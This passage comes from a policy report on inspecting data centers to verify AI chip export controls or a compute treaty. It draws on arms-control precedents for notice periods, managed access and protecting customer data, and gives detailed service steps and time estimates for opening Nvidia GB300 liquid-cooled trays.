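It is less clear whether Nvidia itself can see where the chips are. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, writes that Nvidia can see if chips turn up in a forbidden region. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer, and Korea JoongAng Daily quotes TechCrunch as saying that the software doesn't provide data directly to Nvidia. The data may sit on servers that Nvidia manages while the customer decides who can look at it. In that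 case, a BIS inspector would still have to ask the operator for the records, and the software would do little to expose an operator with something to hide.

The agent also can't report on a chip that is in a crate, switched off or in a server where the agent isn't installed, and a smuggler presumably wouldn't install it. According to Jacobs, the software can't disable a chip, which reassures customers who fear a remote kill switch but leaves enforcement to people. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what happens to a company that ignores it.

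The software's coverage is still small. Nvidia says it covers more than 100,000 GPUs, which is about as many as two data centers with the power that Megaspeed had in Malaysia could hold. The software would be most useful to inspectors as a source of records to check against the machines. On arrival, they could ask for the operator's Fleet Intelligence records, pick machines from them to inspect, and investigate any chip that had stopped reporting since the previous visit.

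Inspections also require money and staff. The Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, which must cover its work on all controlled goods. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that this would close the bureau's resource gap, and they would reserve on-site inspections for high-risk exports. Nvidia has more money, but the *New York Times* counted only about three dozen of its 42,000 employees in global trade compliance, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. Morales (2026), in *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*, relays a report that after pressure from Washington, Nvidia sent field inspectors to customers and phoned them to check that their businesses were genuine. Huang (2026) conceded in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, that no company could stop smuggling alone.

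### How arms-control treaties limit visits

An agreement between governments would have to set how often inspectors may visit, how much notice they give and how long they may stay. New START, the 2010 treaty that limited US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, set exact numbers for all three. Its inspections stopped in 2020 with the pandemic and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The IAEA's inspection rights come from INFCIRC/153 and, in states that have accepted it, from an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors access to more places. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets different terms for different plants. Its strictest routine terms in the table apply to plants that handle "Schedule 2" chemicals, which have some commercial uses but could serve as weapons or ingredients for them.

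| Type of visit | Minimum notice | Team size | Time on site | Yearly limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New START, bases for missiles, submarines and bombers | 32 hours before arrival in the country | Up to 10 | About a day | 10 per side |
| New START, other sites | 32 hours before arrival in the country | Up to 10 | About a day | 8 per side |
| IAEA routine, plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% | 24 hours, with some visits unannounced | Not fixed | Not fixed per visit | Inspector-days, depending on the amount of material |
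| IAEA routine, reactors | One week, with some visits unannounced | Not fixed | Not fixed per visit | 50 inspector-days per reactor |
| IAEA Additional Protocol access | 24 hours, or 2 hours if inspectors are already on the site | Not fixed | Not fixed | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Schedule 2 plants | 48 hours | Not fixed | 96 hours | 2 per site |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, less sensitive plants | 120 hours | Not fixed | 24 hours | 2 per site, plus a national cap |
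| Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspection | 12 hours before arrival in the country | Not fixed | 84 hours | None |

A member state can request a challenge inspection if it suspects another of cheating. No state has ever done so, so the treaty's shortest notice period has never been used.

The yearly national cap on visits to less sensitive chemical plants is three plus 5% of the country's declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. Under this rule, a country with 40 declared data centers would receive at most five visits a year, so an average site would see inspectors once every eight years. That seems too rare to deter anyone who could finish a forbidden training run in months.

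For plants with weapons-usable material, the IAEA's ceiling on inspection time is 30 × √E inspector-days a year, where E is the amount of material in "effective kilograms", a unit that takes enrichment into account. A plant with 900 effective kilograms could receive up to 900 inspector-days, and one with 3,600 up to 1,800. This rule would suit data centers poorly if inspections had to detect a fixed number of altered chips. A site with four times as many chips would then need a sample about four times as large, but the rule would only double the inspectors' time. The total time needed would grow less than fourfold, though, because travel, briefings and paperwork take about as long at a large site as at a small one.

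New START's quota of 18 visits a year suited two countries that had declared a limited number of bases. A similar quota might be enough for an agreement that covered only the largest training sites, but a country could use it up quickly if the agreement also covered ordinary cloud data centers.

### Short notice and the operator's schedule

An operator wants warning so that it can save a checkpoint and move work off the machines that inspectors will ask for. But a cheater can use the same warning to hide evidence. Suppose an operator has altered 1,000 chips in 250 trays, and a crew needs an hour to restore each tray. Ten crews with unaltered parts ready could finish in 25 hours. A week's notice would give them plenty of time. With a day's notice they could restore about 240 trays, and with two hours' notice only about 20.

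Inspectors can give less notice without causing more disruption. Most of a visit is spent reading documents and labels, which the operator doesn't need to prepare for, and only a few machines have to stop. Inspectors could arrive at a day's notice, spend the first hours on the paperwork, and then name the machines they want to see running later that day. The operator wouldn't know which work to move until it got that list, but it would still have a few hours to move it.

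Similarly, under New START, the host country knew that a team was coming but learned which base it would visit only after the team arrived. The host then had to stop moving weapons off the base until the inspection was over. A complete ban on moving hardware would be harder for a data center, where technicians routinely replace failed parts. Inspectors could instead allow repairs while they were on site, as long as every removed part went into a guarded room where they could examine it before it left.

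Operators may propose that inspectors come during planned maintenance, when some machines are off anyway. This would disrupt little work, but a cheater could put everything in order before each maintenance period. Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA takes account of the operating schedule a facility provides and tries to limit practical difficulties, but it may carry out some routine inspections unannounced, at random. A similar compromise for data centers would let operators mark a few periods each year when a visit would do serious harm, such as the last days of a large training run. Inspectors could arrive unannounced at any other time. They would also need to visit occasionally during the protected periods, because otherwise a cheater would schedule forbidden work for those days.

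How much notice inspectors should give also depends on what they are looking for. Moving thousands of servers out of a building takes trucks and many hours, and cameras at the exits would probably record it, so inspectors who are counting chips can give a few days' warning. Someone could restore original firmware much faster. If the agreement depends on detecting altered firmware, inspectors need to arrive within hours or rely on records that the operator can't rewrite.

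### Visiting teams and resident inspectors

Inspectors who live near the site need no travel notice. The 1987 treaty that banned US and Soviet intermediate-range missiles let each side station up to 30 inspectors at the gate of one of the other's missile plants to check what came out. New START dropped permanent monitoring and relied on visiting teams.

The case for resident inspectors is strongest if the agreement uses sealed enclosures, because an inspector has to be present whenever the operator opens one for repair. If 2% of accelerators needed repair each year, a site with 54,000 would have about three openings a day, too many for a visiting team to attend. The operator could instead open the affected enclosures together once a month, but until then it would lose the use of the working accelerators inside them.

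Resident inspectors are expensive because keeping one on duty around the clock takes 1,095 eight-hour shifts a year, or about five full-time people. A team of four that makes two two-day visits a year spends only 16 inspector-days on site. For the price of one round-the-clock post, an inspectorate could pay for dozens of visiting teams, though travel and preparation would narrow the gap. Residents may also grow friendly with the staff they see every day, and rotating inspectors would reduce this risk but add to the cost.

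Visiting teams seem the better choice for export controls, where thousands of chips may go to many buyers in several countries. Resident inspectors make more sense under a treaty that covers a few very large training sites, where a violation would matter most. Operators would probably resist residents more than visitors, because a resident who watches the same halls for a year can learn when a company starts a large training run, how often its hardware fails and which customers are expanding, even without opening a tray.

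## Protecting customer data and trade secrets during a visit

Inspectors can learn a good deal unrelated to the agreement, and much of it belongs to companies that never consented to an inspection. A cloud operator has its own trade secrets, and the racks being inspected also hold its customers' models and data. An operator that can't explain how it will protect all this information has a good reason to keep inspectors out.

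### What an inspector could learn

An inventory that lists each chip's location and user also reveals who the customers are and how much capacity each one rents. Contracts and shipping logs reveal prices and suppliers. In the data hall, an inspector can see how the operator arranges its racks, runs its cables and cools its machines, which a competitor might want to copy. The overall size of a site is harder to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that large data centers are visible in satellite images and generally have a distinctive heat signature.

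The most valuable secrets are inside the servers. The accelerators' memory holds a running model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and whatever customers have sent it. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it.

| Where | What an inspector could learn | After the power goes off |
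|---|---|---|
| Inventory and contracts | Customers' names, rented capacity, prices, suppliers | No change |
| Data hall | Rack layout, wiring, cooling design, names on cages | Still visible, except on status displays |
| Accelerator and processor memory | Model weights, customers' prompts and data, temporary keys | Disappears, usually within seconds |
| Local drives | Saved models, training data, activity logs | Remains |
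| Circuit boards and chips | Firmware, network addresses, passwords, permanent keys | Remains |

Memory chips normally lose their data when the power goes off, but someone who chills them quickly can preserve the contents for minutes or longer, so switching a server off is not quite enough to protect a valuable model. Drives keep their data for years. So does the small management controller in most servers, which staff use to operate the machine remotely and which may store logs and passwords. A chip's attestation key is permanent by design, and erasing it would destroy the chip's proof of identity.

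### Redacted lists, fixed routes and covers

An inspector looking for altered chips doesn't need to know who rents them, so the operator can replace customers' names in the inventory with code numbers. The inspector needs serial numbers only for the chips in the sample, so the operator can commit to the full list of serial numbers and reveal only those.

To keep serial numbers hidden in the inventory, the operator attaches a long random number to each one and runs the two through a hash function, a calculation that turns any input into a short code and can't be reversed in practice. The inventory lists this code next to the chip's rack position. If the inspectors draw line 48,213, the operator gives them the serial number and random number for that line, and they repeat the calculation to check that the code matches. Serial numbers follow a pattern, so without the random number, someone could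 run every plausible serial number through the function and look for matches.

Inspectors who sampled 460 chips at a site with 100,000 would learn fewer than 0.5% of the serial numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes something similar for sales records, which inspectors would spot-check in small samples. A commitment to the list of serial numbers stops the operator from changing an entry after the sample is drawn. It doesn't show that the list is complete or that no chip appears twice, so inspectors still have to count the machines. Commitments do little to keep serial numbers from a government that already has them in its export records, so they are more useful with foreign or international inspectors.

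The operator and inspectors can agree on a route through the building that avoids other customers' areas. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host may tell inspectors at the start which equipment, documents and areas it considers sensitive and irrelevant to the inspection. In a data center, the agreement could specify which corridors inspectors use, but they must still be able to reach any chip in their sample. Otherwise, the operator could put altered chips in the areas it calls sensitive.

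Hosts can cover sensitive equipment that inspectors have to walk past. New START inspectors checked how many warheads a missile carried, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* notes that the treaty was the first to verify actual warhead numbers. The host could drape the warheads and the equipment around them as long as inspectors could still count the warheads. While the host fitted the covers, inspectors could watch or seal the exits so that nobody removed a warhead. In a data hall, a slotted panel could similarly leave a serial number visible while hiding the cables around it.

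The Chemical Weapons Convention has a broader set of rules, known as managed access. Its *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* lets a host shroud computers, log them off, remove papers and, in exceptional cases, admit only one inspector to a room. The host can also restrict chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals are present, which keeps the recipe of a legal product secret. In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation, for instance by partly lifting a cover or letting inspectors look in from a doorway.

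Under managed access, a data center operator that won't open a particular server would have to offer other evidence instead. This duty keeps managed access from becoming a general right to refuse. Attestation might supply part of that evidence. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes using attestation to prove facts such as a model's general architecture without revealing the weights.

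### Where a data center differs from a missile base

Inspectors can count covered racks by eye, as they can covered warheads. But evidence of tampering is on the circuit board, so a cover that hid the board would hide the evidence too. Covers can therefore be used when confirming that chips are present and to screen off neighboring machines, but they can't protect the tray under examination. The operator has to remove the secrets from that tray and leave the hardware in view. Some of what remains visible, including the board's layout, belongs to the chip's designer.

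The secrets of a missile base and its warheads belong to the state that signed the treaty, but a data center may hold the secrets of hundreds of companies from countries that signed no agreement. Covers used to hide equipment also have to let running machines stay cool. Even a liquid-cooled rack may need moving air for some of its parts, so a sheet over its vents could overheat it. Free-standing screens in the aisle would be safer.

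The two sides should settle these details well before a visit. In a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, up to 108 hours may pass between the team's arrival in the country and its access to the site, partly because the sides may need to negotiate the site's boundary. An operator could restore many altered trays in that time. The convention avoids some of this delay at plants with a standing facility agreement, where inspectors have unimpeded access within the limits it sets. A similar agreement for each large data center could list the corridors, covers and tools in advance.

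### Clearing a server before anyone opens it

Inspectors should begin with checks that expose little, such as the counts and identifier checks that Scher and Thiergart describe. If they do need to see a board, the operator can clear the server in this order:

1. The inspectors name the tray and put a seal across its front while it is still running.
2. The chips on the tray answer an attestation request, which records the state of their firmware.
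3. The operator drains the tray by moving its work to another machine.
4. The operator overwrites the memory and shuts the tray down.
5. A technician removes the local drives and locks them in a container that both sides seal.
6. The chips' firmware storage stays in place, and the technician breaks the front seal in the inspectors' presence and slides out the tray.

An H100 can overwrite its 80 gigabytes of memory in well under a second. A drive that holds 15 terabytes and writes 5 gigabytes per second would need 50 minutes, so it is easier to take the drive out. If the drive encrypts its contents, the operator can also make them unreadable by deleting the key, as long as the operator has another copy of anything the customer needs.

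Clearing a server can also destroy evidence. An operator that had altered the firmware might want to reinstall the original version and describe this as a security measure. The early attestation request and the rule against touching the firmware storage are meant to prevent this, although a skillfully altered chip might still return a normal attestation reply. The seal can't prevent remote changes, so the attestation request should follow within minutes of naming the tray. The drives may also hold evidence, since a server can load altered software from a drive each time it starts. Both sides should keep the sealed container in the building until they have settled the findings. If the inspectors need something from a drive, the operator can search it on its own machine while they watch.

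Clearing also erases any sign of what the chips were computing, which makes a separate record of that work more important. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes monitoring devices that give inspectors only hashes of the data passing between machines, while the operator keeps the data itself. Inspectors can later pick some hashes at random and have the matching data analyzed in a secure on-site room, and only an answer in an agreed format leaves the building.

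Permanent keys need another kind of protection. On site, the operator can forbid inspectors from connecting probes to the chip. If a chip goes to a laboratory that might extract its key, whoever maintains the chip registry should stop accepting that key. The operator should also change any passwords stored on the tray's management controller.

### Whose instruments to use

An inspector's laptop or camera could carry malicious software or make secret recordings, and an inspector could leave behind a transmitter as small as a cable adapter. But if the operator supplies the equipment, the inspectors can't rule out that someone has programmed it to report every chip as genuine. A reader that shows only "match" or "no match" protects the most secrets but is also the easiest to rig, because the inspectors see none of the data behind the result.

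Under New START, inspectors brought their own tape measures, flashlights and seals, which are easy to check, but they couldn't use personal electronics at the site. The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities* let the host impound any item that, in its opinion, could do something unrelated to the inspection. The host supplied a commercially available digital camera and took the pictures, and both sides signed the prints. The photographed object had to fill at least 80% of the picture's width or height. This rule also suits a data center because it leaves little room in the picture for neighboring racks.

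Inspectors still have to worry that someone will alter the picture. For remote inspections, Avellar and Grunewald recommend cameras with an identity certificate, a credential in the hardware that shows which camera produced the footage. An operator's camera with such a credential could sign each picture, which would make later changes detectable. The signature wouldn't prove that the scene was real, though, because the camera would also sign a picture of a forged label.

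Both sides can also test a tool together before the visit. Under New START, the host supplied the satellite receivers that confirmed the position of a missile silo. The two sides first tested the receivers at two places with known coordinates, one picked by the escort and one by an inspector. The inspectors then sealed the receivers in a case, which the escort carried to the silo. For a data center, the sides could test an attestation reader on a mix of genuine and deliberately altered chips. This would catch a crude fake, but not a reader that works correctly until a certain date or until it receives a hidden signal.

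Choosing equipment at random makes it riskier for the host to rig it. Under New START, when the two sides agreed to use the host's radiation detectors, the host stored up to three sets at each entry point. The inspecting side could examine and seal them beforehand, and its inspectors later chose which set to use. Inspectors at a data center could go further by asking for ten identical readers, using one chosen at random and taking the other nine apart. If the operator had rigged only one reader, the inspectors would have a 10% chance of using it, while rigging all ten would leave nine in which they could find the tampering.

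This works only if the inspectors can recognize a rigged reader when they dismantle it. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can hide a malicious function in a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any circuitry. Choosing readers at random also doesn't help if all ten share a flaw that one side knows about. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* therefore treats any chip as untrusted, even after inspection, unless it was made in the country that relies on it. Baker and colleagues think states could still, with difficulty, build monitoring devices that both sides accept. They suggest a simple, standard, published design, with physical scans, tear-downs of random samples, and limits on what the devices can send.

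Attestation avoids part of the dispute because neither side has to trust the other's computer. An inspector can write down a fresh random number and have the operator's technician enter it on the operator's computer. The chip signs a reply that includes the number, and the operator checks that the file contains only this signed reply before handing it over. The inspector then verifies the signature on a trusted computer outside the hall. The inspector still has to confirm that the reply came from the chip on the declared tray. Microscope and X-ray images carry no signature from the chip, so this method doesn't work for them.

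The inspectors also need watching. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection team can't include nationals of the country that requested the inspection or the country being inspected. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes letting the host require inspectors of diverse backgrounds who watch one another, because a foreign government might otherwise recruit them to steal secrets. But each added nationality may give another government a chance to learn those secrets.

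Another safeguard is to search people as they leave, which Baker and colleagues propose for computing clusters that two sides guard jointly. Guards may miss a memory card the size of a fingernail, and a search can't stop inspectors from remembering what they saw. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids inspectors from keeping irrelevant material, but they could easily remember a competitor's name on a cage. Redaction and covers protect small facts like this better than any search.

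### What the operator owes its customers

Security standards already cover visitors and repair staff, and much of what they require would apply to inspectors. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm assesses a company's security controls. The criteria call for limiting physical access to authorized people and protecting equipment until nobody can recover data from it. ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, has similar controls for visitors, storage media and the reuse of equipment. Neither forbids an outside inspection or sets a deadline for telling customers about one.

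FedRAMP, the US program that approves cloud services for federal agencies, draws on a government catalogue of security controls. One control covers maintenance workers who lack the necessary clearance. Approved staff must escort and supervise these workers, and before work starts, the operator must clear all volatile memory and remove or disconnect the drives. An operator that already does this for repairs could follow nearly the same procedure for inspectors.

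Contracts may be a bigger obstacle. Cloud providers typically promise not to disclose a customer's content unless the law requires it, and to tell the customer first if the law allows. An inspection under a national law that carries out a treaty would probably fit this exception, but a visit the operator agreed to in a sales contract with a chip designer might not. European data protection law is stricter. A company that processes personal data for a customer can generally depart from the customer's instructions only if EU or member state law requires it, so a demand from the US government may not be enough.

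Clearing the server first avoids much of this problem, because content isn't disclosed to inspectors who never have access to it. Operators would still be wise to add an inspection clause to their contracts. They could use it to explain that inspectors may examine the hardware, that the operator will clear it beforehand, and that the customer will be told about the visit only afterwards, since earlier notice could warn a customer doing forbidden work.

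### A rack shared by three customers

Suppose a rack holds 72 accelerators on 18 trays. A model developer rents ten trays, a bank rents five for its chatbot, and a group of hospitals rents three. The operator's inventory lists 72 coded serial numbers and their positions, but not the customers' names. On the morning of the visit, the inspectors draw an accelerator on the twelfth tray. They don't need to know that the bank is using it.

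The inspectors seal the front of the tray, and its four accelerators respond to the attestation request. The operator moves the chatbot to a spare server, clears the tray's memory and locks up the drives. Meanwhile, staff put a screen in front of the whole rack with an opening at the twelfth tray, because screening each customer's trays separately would show how the three customers divide the rack.

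If the rack's design allows it, the other 17 trays keep running while a technician slides out the bank's tray. The inspectors examine the board, and the operator photographs the serial number and anything that looks suspicious. Inspecting a shared part would be more disruptive. For example, opening a switch that connects all the trays would require the operator to move all three customers' work, since all of it may pass through that switch.

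Before the tray goes back, the operator's technicians check it for anything the inspectors might have left behind. The operator then tells the bank when it opened the tray and how it protected the data. The developer and the hospitals could receive a shorter notice that inspectors visited the hall but did not open their machines.

Hospitals that rent accelerators might want a contract that bars inspectors from the server trays they use. The operator can't be allowed to offer one, because it could then hide altered chips by renting them to a friendly company that always refuses inspection.

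## Reaching an accelerator in a liquid-cooled rack

Even after the operator has cleared a tray, inspectors can't see the chips on it, because a metal cooling plate covers each accelerator. The tray also sits in a rack that draws about as much power as a hundred American homes. Manufacturers' service manuals describe much of the work needed to reach a chip, because technicians do similar work when parts fail. The manuals list few durations, so most of those below are assumptions.

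### Inside the rack

Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, which first shipped in 2025, has 18 compute trays with four accelerators and two conventional processors each. Nine more trays hold switches, and cartridges of copper cable at the back of the rack connect every accelerator to every switch tray in a network Nvidia calls NVLink. Lenovo, which sells a version of the rack, puts its power draw at 135 kilowatts, with peaks of 155. The previous model, the GB200, has the same layout and draws about 120 kilowatts, according to Nvidia's *Hardware*. Coolant flows through two vertical pipes at the back, called manifolds, and then through the plates on top of the chips.

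The successor, Vera Rubin NVL72, has the same number of chips and trays, but Nvidia redesigned the inside of the tray. Parts now plug into a midplane, a circuit board across the middle of the tray, instead of connecting through loose cables.

| | GB300 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 4 per tray, 72 per rack | 4 per tray, 72 per rack |
| Conventional processors | 2 per tray, 36 per rack | 2 per tray, 36 per rack |
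| Power supplies | 198 or 264 kW | 440 kW |
| Weight | 29 kg per tray | About 1,800 kg per rack |
| Cooling | About 90% liquid, the rest air | Entirely liquid |
| Inside the tray | Cables and eight fans | Midplane, with no cables, hoses or fans |

The Vera Rubin power figure comes from Gigabyte's *AI DLC Rack NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, which lists four power shelves of 110 kilowatts each. The rack probably draws much less than the combined 440 kilowatts, since a GB300 rack's power shelves can also supply far more than it uses.

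Google and Huawei divide their machines differently from Nvidia. A rack of Google's TPU v4, an older generation, holds 64 chips on 16 trays, and optical switches join up to 64 racks into one pod. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 spreads 384 accelerators over 12 racks and uses four more racks for the network. Each of its servers holds eight accelerators, so removing one server would stop twice as many accelerators as removing an Nvidia tray. Both designs have their own couplings and locks, and the steps and times below apply only to Nvidia's racks.

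### Pulling out a tray

Only a trained technician may remove a compute tray, according to Lenovo's *Remove a compute tray*. Inspectors who watch the work will need hearing protection, because the noise behind a busy rack is about 92 decibels by Lenovo's estimate. It makes sense to do as much of the work as possible in a quieter room, if the inspectors can keep the tray in sight on the way there.

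Once the operator has moved the work elsewhere, the technician shuts the tray down and unplugs the cables at the front. It is unclear whether the other 17 trays can keep running. Lenovo tells the technician to power off the tray but refers to its instructions for powering off the rack. In its service manual for the DGX GB200, its own version of the rack, Nvidia (2025) tells technicians to power down only the affected tray when they replace a drive, but the tray stays in the rack during that job. An operator should ask the manufacturer about this before the first inspection, since stopping the whole rack would idle 72 accelerators instead of four.

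The technician then opens a handle on each side, slides the tray out until it stops, presses two latches and moves the tray onto a lift. The two coolant couplings, the power connection and the four NVLink connectors are at the back. Lenovo lists no separate step for detaching them, so they evidently disconnect as the tray slides out. The couplings seal themselves when disconnected, though a few drops may escape, and Lenovo requires a spill kit, gloves and eye protection. Its main safety warning is about electric shock from spilled water. The technician must also have only one tray open at a time, because opening several could tip the rack over.

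The connectors are probably the easiest part to damage. The technician covers them as soon as the tray is out, and covers on the rack's cable cartridges keep dust out of the matching connectors. Lenovo's *Install a compute tray to the rack* prohibits using a tray if any connector is damaged, missing or dirty, so a single bent contact could put a tray with four accelerators out of use. Damage on the rack's side could be worse, because the technician would have to replace a cartridge that serves many trays.

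If the tray is leaving for repair, the technician next drains the coolant. One hose runs from the left coupling to a container, and a compressor blows air in through the right coupling at 25 pounds per square inch for about five minutes. The technician then fills the tray with nitrogen to the same pressure and attaches a tag listing the date, pressure, coolant type and technician's name. This requires a compressor, a nitrogen cylinder and several special hose kits, which an inspection team can't easily carry. Sites that maintain their own racks should already have this equipment.

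Inspectors who only want to look at the circuit board could probably skip this step, because the coolant stays sealed inside the tray. They would have to leave the cooling plates alone.

### What is visible with the cooling plates on

Technicians remove the tray's cover without tools to reach drives and network cards. Inspectors could look inside while the tray rests on its rails, but Nvidia warns customers not to use equipment on rails as a workspace, so a bench is safer for anything beyond a quick photograph.

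With the cover off a GB300 tray, inspectors should be able to see the drive bays, the power distribution board, the fans, many of the cables and the small boards that staff use to manage the machine remotely. These parts are worth checking because someone could spy on the tray or control it by adding a device to a cable or replacing a management board. Comparing the tray with photographs of an unaltered one might reveal either change.

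Cold plates would hide the accelerators and their memory from inspectors. In Lenovo's version, plates also cover the two conventional processors and the fast network chips. The plates hide the markings on these packages and the solder around them, and may cover some of the power regulators too. A thin camera on a flexible cable might show part of the gap between a plate and the board, but not enough to rule out tampering under the plate. Inspectors also can't see the underside of the board unless a technician unscrews it from the tray.

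The Vera Rubin tray has no loose cables, so an inspector would probably notice an added wire. But the tray also has no fans and relies on liquid for all its cooling, so cold plates probably cover more of its components and make them harder to inspect.

### Removing a cooling plate

Operators have no standard procedure for exposing a GB300 accelerator on site. Lenovo's *Hardware replacement procedures* covers every part that Lenovo considers serviceable in the rack, including drives, switch trays, manifolds and cable cartridges. It lists the compute tray as a single item and gives no procedure for removing a cooling plate, circuit board or accelerator. When an accelerator fails, the technician replaces the whole tray and sends the old one away.

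Instructions for related machines give some idea of what the work would involve. Another liquid-cooled Lenovo server uses the GB200 NVL4, an assembly with four accelerators of the same generation as the GB200. To remove its board, a technician needs a removal fixture, a torque wrench, special handles for the cooling plates and two jigs, one of them for the thermal material between chip and plate (Lenovo). The technician also has to support the connected plates and pipes with a carrier, because bending them could damage the water loop. Lenovo's instructions for removing such a loop include unscrewing conduction plates, cleaning putty pads off the metal with alcohol and attaching a bracket to hold the loop in shape.

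Lenovo's servers with B200 accelerators are no easier to work on. Lenovo's *Remove the rear B200 GPU cold plate module* requires two people and a lifting device that can support 181 kilograms. Technicians may have to remove a fan bracket with twelve screws and move the manifold for the rear plates out of the way before they can take off the front plates (Lenovo). None of these instructions includes a time estimate. It seems reasonable to guess that a practiced technician would need an hour to remove the plates from a GB300 tray and another to refit them. A first attempt could take much longer.

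Removing a plate is also the step of an inspection most likely to damage a healthy chip. A technician who tightens the screws unevenly when refitting the plate can crack the silicon or leave a gap in the thermal material, so that the chip overheats weeks later. The operator would then blame the inspectors, and neither side could easily prove what caused the failure. Photographs of the thermal material and temperature tests before and after the inspection would help settle such disputes.

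Wiping off old thermal material can also destroy evidence. A disturbed or mismatched layer may be a sign that someone has separated the two surfaces before, so inspectors should photograph both surfaces before the technician cleans them. The operator can then expect any later inspection to find fresh material, so the inspectors should record why it is there.

### The smallest unit that can leave the rack

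Inspectors may need to send a chip to a laboratory, and on older machines they can take one accelerator and leave its neighbors. The version of Nvidia's H100 for large servers is a module that plugs into a board with several others, so a technician can detach one. Customers aren't meant to do this themselves, though. Nvidia's *DGX H100/H200 Service Manual* explains how to replace fans, power supplies and memory, but not accelerators.

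Dell publishes instructions for replacing a GPU in its PowerEdge XE9640, a liquid-cooled server from the H100 generation. The GPU module comes out individually, but the technician first has to disconnect the system board, unhook numbered cooling hoses and slide the board toward the back of the server.

On the GB300, the smallest unit with a published removal procedure is the tray, which holds four accelerators and two processors, split evenly between two circuit boards. The processor is soldered in place, and Lenovo says replacing it means replacing the whole board. Lenovo is less clear about how the accelerators are attached, calling them SXM, Nvidia's name for a plug-in module, in several places and "onboard" elsewhere. Either way, a technician following the manual would not remove an individual accelerator. Nvidia says the Vera Rubin tray also has two boards, each with two accelerators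 and a processor.

Randomly sampling individual chips therefore takes several times as many out of service. The plan for a site with 100,000 chips called for 22 deep examinations. On GB300 hardware, these would remove 22 trays holding 88 accelerators, unless some of the sampled chips shared a tray. If a repair depot could split the trays and send only the relevant boards, the laboratory would receive 44 accelerators and 22 processors. The laboratory would then need to detach the sampled chips from the boards with heat, which could damage the other parts.

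### Putting the tray back

If the technician removed the cooling plates, the tray needs a leak test before it returns to a powered rack. Lenovo has technicians compare the nitrogen pressure of a tray arriving from a depot with the figure on its tag. The pressure always falls a little over time, but a large drop suggests a leak. After an inspection, the operator could likewise fill the tray with nitrogen and watch the gauge. A bad seal should show within half an hour, but a slow leak might take days.

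To refill the tray, the technician pumps in coolant until no more bubbles appear, then opens and closes a valve several times to release trapped air. The coolant must be an approved type, and the operator should use the one already in the rack. The technician then refits the rails with a torque screwdriver, uncovers the connectors, slides the tray in and reconnects the cables. The rack's own leak sensors can catch some faults after the tray is back.

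Nvidia recommends a stress test after any servicing of its GB200 rack. The test takes about 20 minutes and covers the accelerators, processors, memory and storage. It would probably catch a dead or badly overheating accelerator. An operator returning the tray to a large training run may want a longer test that includes the links to other trays.

The table gives an estimate for one GB300 tray, assuming the technicians, tools and replacement materials are ready. The estimate starts after the operator has moved the work off the tray and cleared its memory.

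| Step | Minutes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down the tray and unplug its cables | 10 | Assumed |
| Slide it out, support it and cover the connectors | 15 | Assumed |
| Open the cover and examine what is visible | 30 | Assumed |
| Empty the coolant | 15 | About 5 published, the rest assumed |
| Remove the cooling plates | 60 | Assumed |
| Photograph and examine the chip packages | 30 | Assumed |
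| Refit the plates with new thermal material | 60 | Assumed |
| Test for leaks with nitrogen | 30 | Assumed |
| Refill with coolant and release trapped air | 15 | Assumed |
| Return the tray to the rack and reconnect it | 15 | Assumed |
| Start up and run the stress test | 40 | About 20 published, the rest assumed |

The full examination takes an estimated 5 hours and 20 minutes. Only 25 minutes of that comes from manufacturers' published times, and the rest is guesswork. If the inspectors leave the cooling plates and coolant alone, the total falls to 1 hour and 50 minutes. Someone could replace most of the guesses with measurements in a day by timing the disassembly of a spare tray.

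An operator with a spare tray can shorten the interruption. The technician replaces the sampled tray with the spare, so the slot is out of service for about 80 minutes however long the inspectors spend at the bench. The slot then loses about 5 GPU-hours, compared with about 21 for a full examination without a spare. A synchronous job can lose far more if the operator hasn't prepared for the stop.

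Lenovo recommends that customers keep spare trays equal to at least 2% of those in use. A site with 100,000 accelerators has 25,000 trays, so it would keep about 500 spares, and 22 deep examinations would use fewer than one in twenty of them. But the operator keeps these spares for breakdowns, and an inspector who wanted to open 230 trays at once would use almost half. Spares also need to be on the inventory, because otherwise an operator could hand over a good tray and put an altered one in its place.

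### Warranties and service contracts

Under Lenovo's *Parts list*, only trained service technicians may install field-replaceable units, while customers can change simpler parts themselves. For work on some cooling plates, the technician must also be certified by Lenovo's service arm, according to *Front B200 GPU cold plate module replacement (trained technician only)*.

Nvidia is stricter with its own GB200 rack. Customers can replace cache drives, power supplies and the modules that manage the power supplies, but they have to use parts from Nvidia. For anything else, they have to contact Nvidia. The company also tells customers to read its terms and conditions before trying to modify or repair the machine.

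None of these manuals has a rule about inspections. Opening a tray might void the warranty, depending on the contract, so the operator should get the manufacturer's written consent before anyone opens one. The consent should specify the permitted steps and who pays if a chip fails. Without it, the operator could reasonably refuse to let anyone remove a cooling plate, even if it had agreed to inspections in general.

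The manufacturer could send its own technicians, which would solve the warranty problem for a US export-control inspection. This would work less well between rival governments, because China might not trust an Nvidia employee to open an American tray and expose everything in it, and the United States might object to Chinese technicians handling the same tray. The two sides could instead train a mixed team on spare trays and have the manufacturer certify its members. Inspectors would still have to watch whoever opens the tray, since that technician could easily hide or create a problem.

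### Are newer trays faster to service?

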